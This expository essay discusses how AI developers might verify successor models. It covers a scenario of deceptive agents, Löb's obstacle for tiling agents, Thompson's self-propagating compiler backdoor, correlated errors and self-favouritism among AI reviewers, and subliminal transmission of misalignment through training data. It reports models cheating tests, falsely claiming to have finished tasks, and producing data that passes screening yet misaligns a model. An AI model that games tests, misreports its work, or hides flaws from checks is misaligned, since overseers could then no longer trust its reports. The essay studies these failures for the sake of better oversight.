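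*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes people in this position. Its fictional company uses Agent-2 to help supervise the more capable Agent-3, because people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. As honesty training continues, the researchers catch Agent-3 in fewer deceptions, but they can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. In the slower of the scenario's two endings, the company discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, as recounted in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The scenario was offered as one of many possible futures and isn't evidence of how often this would happen. It does show why the repair rate is so hard to estimate, since detected deceptions can fall either because training works or because the model gets better at hiding them.

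### When a reasoner can trust its successor

Some researchers have asked whether an agent could ever be certain that its successor was safe. The agent can't predict everything a smarter successor will do, because then it would already be as smart. The paper introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle. The agent must instead have general reasons to trust how the successor thinks.

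Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". The name refers to a good property repeating from one agent to the next, like a pattern of tiles across a floor. Their agents act only when they can prove that an action meets their goal. One might expect such an agent to trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets in the way. For any system of proof T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic,

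if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X.

A system that could guarantee the truth of everything it proves could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods.

*Working through a small tiling result* illustrates the obstacle with a program that faces two kinds of question. Someone may offer it chocolate, which it should accept, or show it another program and ask whether it accepts that program as its successor. It should accept a successor only if every later program in the line will keep accepting chocolate. The obvious design accepts a successor when it can prove this.

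If the program is shown an exact copy of itself, it can easily prove that the copy takes chocolate. But the copy will also accept any successor that it can prove good, so the original must prove that any successor the copy can prove good really is good. The two have the same proof system, so if the original could prove this, Löb's theorem would let it prove that even a program that refuses chocolate is good. A program with a consistent proof system must therefore reject its own copy.

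Researchers have found several ways round this. A strong system of proof can vouch for a weaker one, so each agent could build a slightly weaker successor, but a simple chain of this kind eventually becomes too weak to continue. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless series of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set level of strength. The chocolate program can accept its copy if it instead has a slightly different requirement, that each successor will come with its own proof of goodness when the time comes. The post that describes this solution calls it brittle.

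Reasoning with probabilities is a more natural way to avoid the problem posed by Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason this way. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that learns to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before it has time to settle them. Roughly, if this reasoner learns that it will later be more than 90% confident in a claim, it becomes about 90% confident now. It can therefore trust its own future thinking without contradiction. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the bounds on how long this takes as poor.

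Demski and colleagues sketched proofs that certain agents would have no reason to modify themselves. One proof assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They say such theorems are still far from providing much practical advice.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) doubted that Löb's obstacle matters much for real AI, because AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning rather than logic. MIRI also thought that real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor, with probabilistic methods as a partial way around it. But few developers expect to have a proof that their next model is safe, so ruling one out makes little difference to them.

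The more important limit is that these theorems are about whether an agent can trust its successor consistently, and a consistent agent can still be wrong. Demski and colleagues use "trust" to mean that one agent wouldn't choose to modify another, so a scheming AI might completely trust a scheming successor. A property that tiles well will persist whether it is good or bad, so such a theorem could describe a flaw that nobody ever repairs.

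An agent can also trust its successors too much. *A simple model of the Loebstacle* warns that some weaker solutions allow an agent to procrastinate forever, because it always trusts its successors to do what it is putting off. A series of AIs that each left the hardest alignment problem to the next, more capable generation would make the same mistake.

A result useful to people would cover trust between different kinds of reasoner. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats humans building an AI and an AI building its successor as versions of one problem, and notes that things can go wrong even if the successor isn't malicious, since the first agent may not fully understand its own goals. Demski is now trying to model the human case directly. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a description of a research project for trainees, proposes using one logical inductor to represent human progress in science and philosophy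 and another to represent AI's, to study when one should trust the other.

### The compiler that hid its own flaw

Programmers have had a concrete version of this problem since at least 1984, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave a lecture about compilers. Programmers usually build a new version of a compiler by running its source code through the old version, so each generation produces the next. Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how someone could use this to hide a flaw:

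1. Add a rule to the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it inserts a secret way in.
2. Add another rule so that, whenever it translates a compiler, it inserts both rules.
3. Build the altered compiler, then delete both rules from the source code.

Anyone who inspects the source code from then on will find nothing wrong. But when they use the altered compiler to build a new one from that clean code, the new compiler will contain both rules, and so will every later generation. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes the moral Thompson draws: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

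Few people could follow that advice, and David A. Wheeler later showed that they don't have to. His 2009 doctoral dissertation describes a check called diverse double-compiling, which uses a second compiler made by someone else. The tester uses it to translate the suspect compiler's clean source code, which produces a new compiler. The new compiler's machine code will differ from the suspect compiler's, because a different program translated it, but it should behave the same way. The tester then uses the new compiler to translate the same source code again. If nothing is hidden in the suspect compiler, this second result should match it bit for bit. A mismatch suggests that the suspect compiler contains something that isn't in its source code.

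Wheeler's method uses a second compiler to check the first. The second compiler can have bugs, or even hidden rules of its own, as long as they don't affect the test in the same way as the first compiler's. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

AI developers can't copy Wheeler's method exactly, because no readable document specifies everything a neural network should do, as source code does for a compiler. Two differently built AIs that assess the same successor also won't produce identical reports, even if both are sound. People have to find out which is wrong when they disagree, and whether both have made the same mistake when they agree. Still, as in Wheeler's method, a checker is useful to the extent that it lacks the flaws of what it checks.

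### What would count as independent among AI models

Using many copies of one model is the weakest kind of check. Suppose each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a new model. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

But suppose they are copies, and there is a 10% chance that the flaw falls in a blind spot they all share. Outside the blind spot, each misses one flaw in nine, so each still misses 20% overall. The chance that all three miss it is now

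0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10%.

That is about twelve times as high, and a thousand more copies would hardly reduce it.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in safety assessments to be correlated for several reasons. AI agents may share weights, data and a training process. If developers trained them with the same reward model, a program that grades answers during training, they may all have its biases. Human reviewers also share biases, and separate studies may use the same methods and assumptions.

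The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. Several studies might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, and all of them would become unreliable at once if the next generation learned to do so. If an AI invents a new measure of alignment, a flaw in that measure may also affect every later study that uses it.

AI reviewers could still catch things that people miss, and vice versa. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming as scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake. Training on human approval makes an AI's mistakes harder for people to catch, because it tends to remove the ones they notice.

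A model trained on a related model's output can also pick up traits that nobody intended to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, and the copy's preference for owls rose sharply. In another test, a model trained on numbers from a misaligned model also became misaligned, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations.

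The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, the versions developers start from before further training. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a small step of training on a teacher's output moves a student towards the teacher if both started with the same weights. Much as with Thompson's compiler, people could inspect every line of the training data, find nothing wrong and still pass on the flaw. The role of a shared base model also suggests that a model with a different origin is less likely to inherit this kind of flaw, which would make it more useful as an independent check.

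*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect depends on a few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Developers may therefore be able to prevent accidental transmission with little effort, though a scheming model that chose the training data might look for a method that is harder to disrupt. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues report that Claude, on their instructions and after enough attempts, produced training data that passed safety screening but still misaligned a small model.

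Shared origins also affect how models judge one another. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models asked to grade summaries tended to rate their own above ones that people considered equally good. This favouritism grew when the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges also favour models whose mistakes are similar to their own. A developer that asked Agent 1 to compare candidates for Agent 2 might therefore get the one most like Agent 1.

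Using a different company's model would improve independence, but probably by less than it appears. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that both answered wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Companies train their models on much of the same text, often with similar methods. The paper's questions had known answers, so the overlap could be larger or smaller when models judge alignment research.

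A check can also be independent for one flaw and not for another. A rival company's model would probably be a good check on a hidden loyalty passed between copies of Claude, but a poor one on a mistaken idea about alignment that both companies' models had learned from the same papers. People are better at catching mistakes that AIs share, though worse at checking anything too fast or complex for them to follow. An older model that people tested thoroughly may lack the new model's flaws, but it may also be too weak to recognise them. A developer would therefore do better to use a few of these different checks than many copies of the best one.

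### What developers disclose about their own checks

Some developers already use a model to help test that same model. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says that staff used the model extensively to debug the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results, partly because they were short of time. It acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the measurements. The same month, OpenAI announced that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to debug the model's own training and diagnose its test results. Neither disclosure is evidence that a model tampered with anything, and people could still read the code. But both companies began letting a model work on the evidence used to assess it well before its methods became too opaque for people to understand.

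Models sometimes misreport their work, at least on tasks they can't complete. Bowkis and colleagues cite system cards reporting that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. These are special cases, but an AI assessing a successor would be in much the same position if the successor were too hard to assess, and it might report that it had done the job anyway.

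The developers could measure this because they knew in advance that nobody could complete the tasks, so any claim of success had to be false. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for alignment research. One team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. If the second team finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the developer can estimate how often its reviewers miss errors of that kind, and doesn't have to rely on the reviewers' assessment of themselves.

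A developer could test Agent 1 in the same way, by secretly planting a flaw in a copy of Agent 2 and seeing whether Agent 1's opaque method detects it. People could score the result without understanding the method, but they would need to know how to create the flaw. That is easy enough for sycophancy. To test for scheming, they would have to train a model to imitate scheming and hope that a method that caught the imitation would also catch real scheming.
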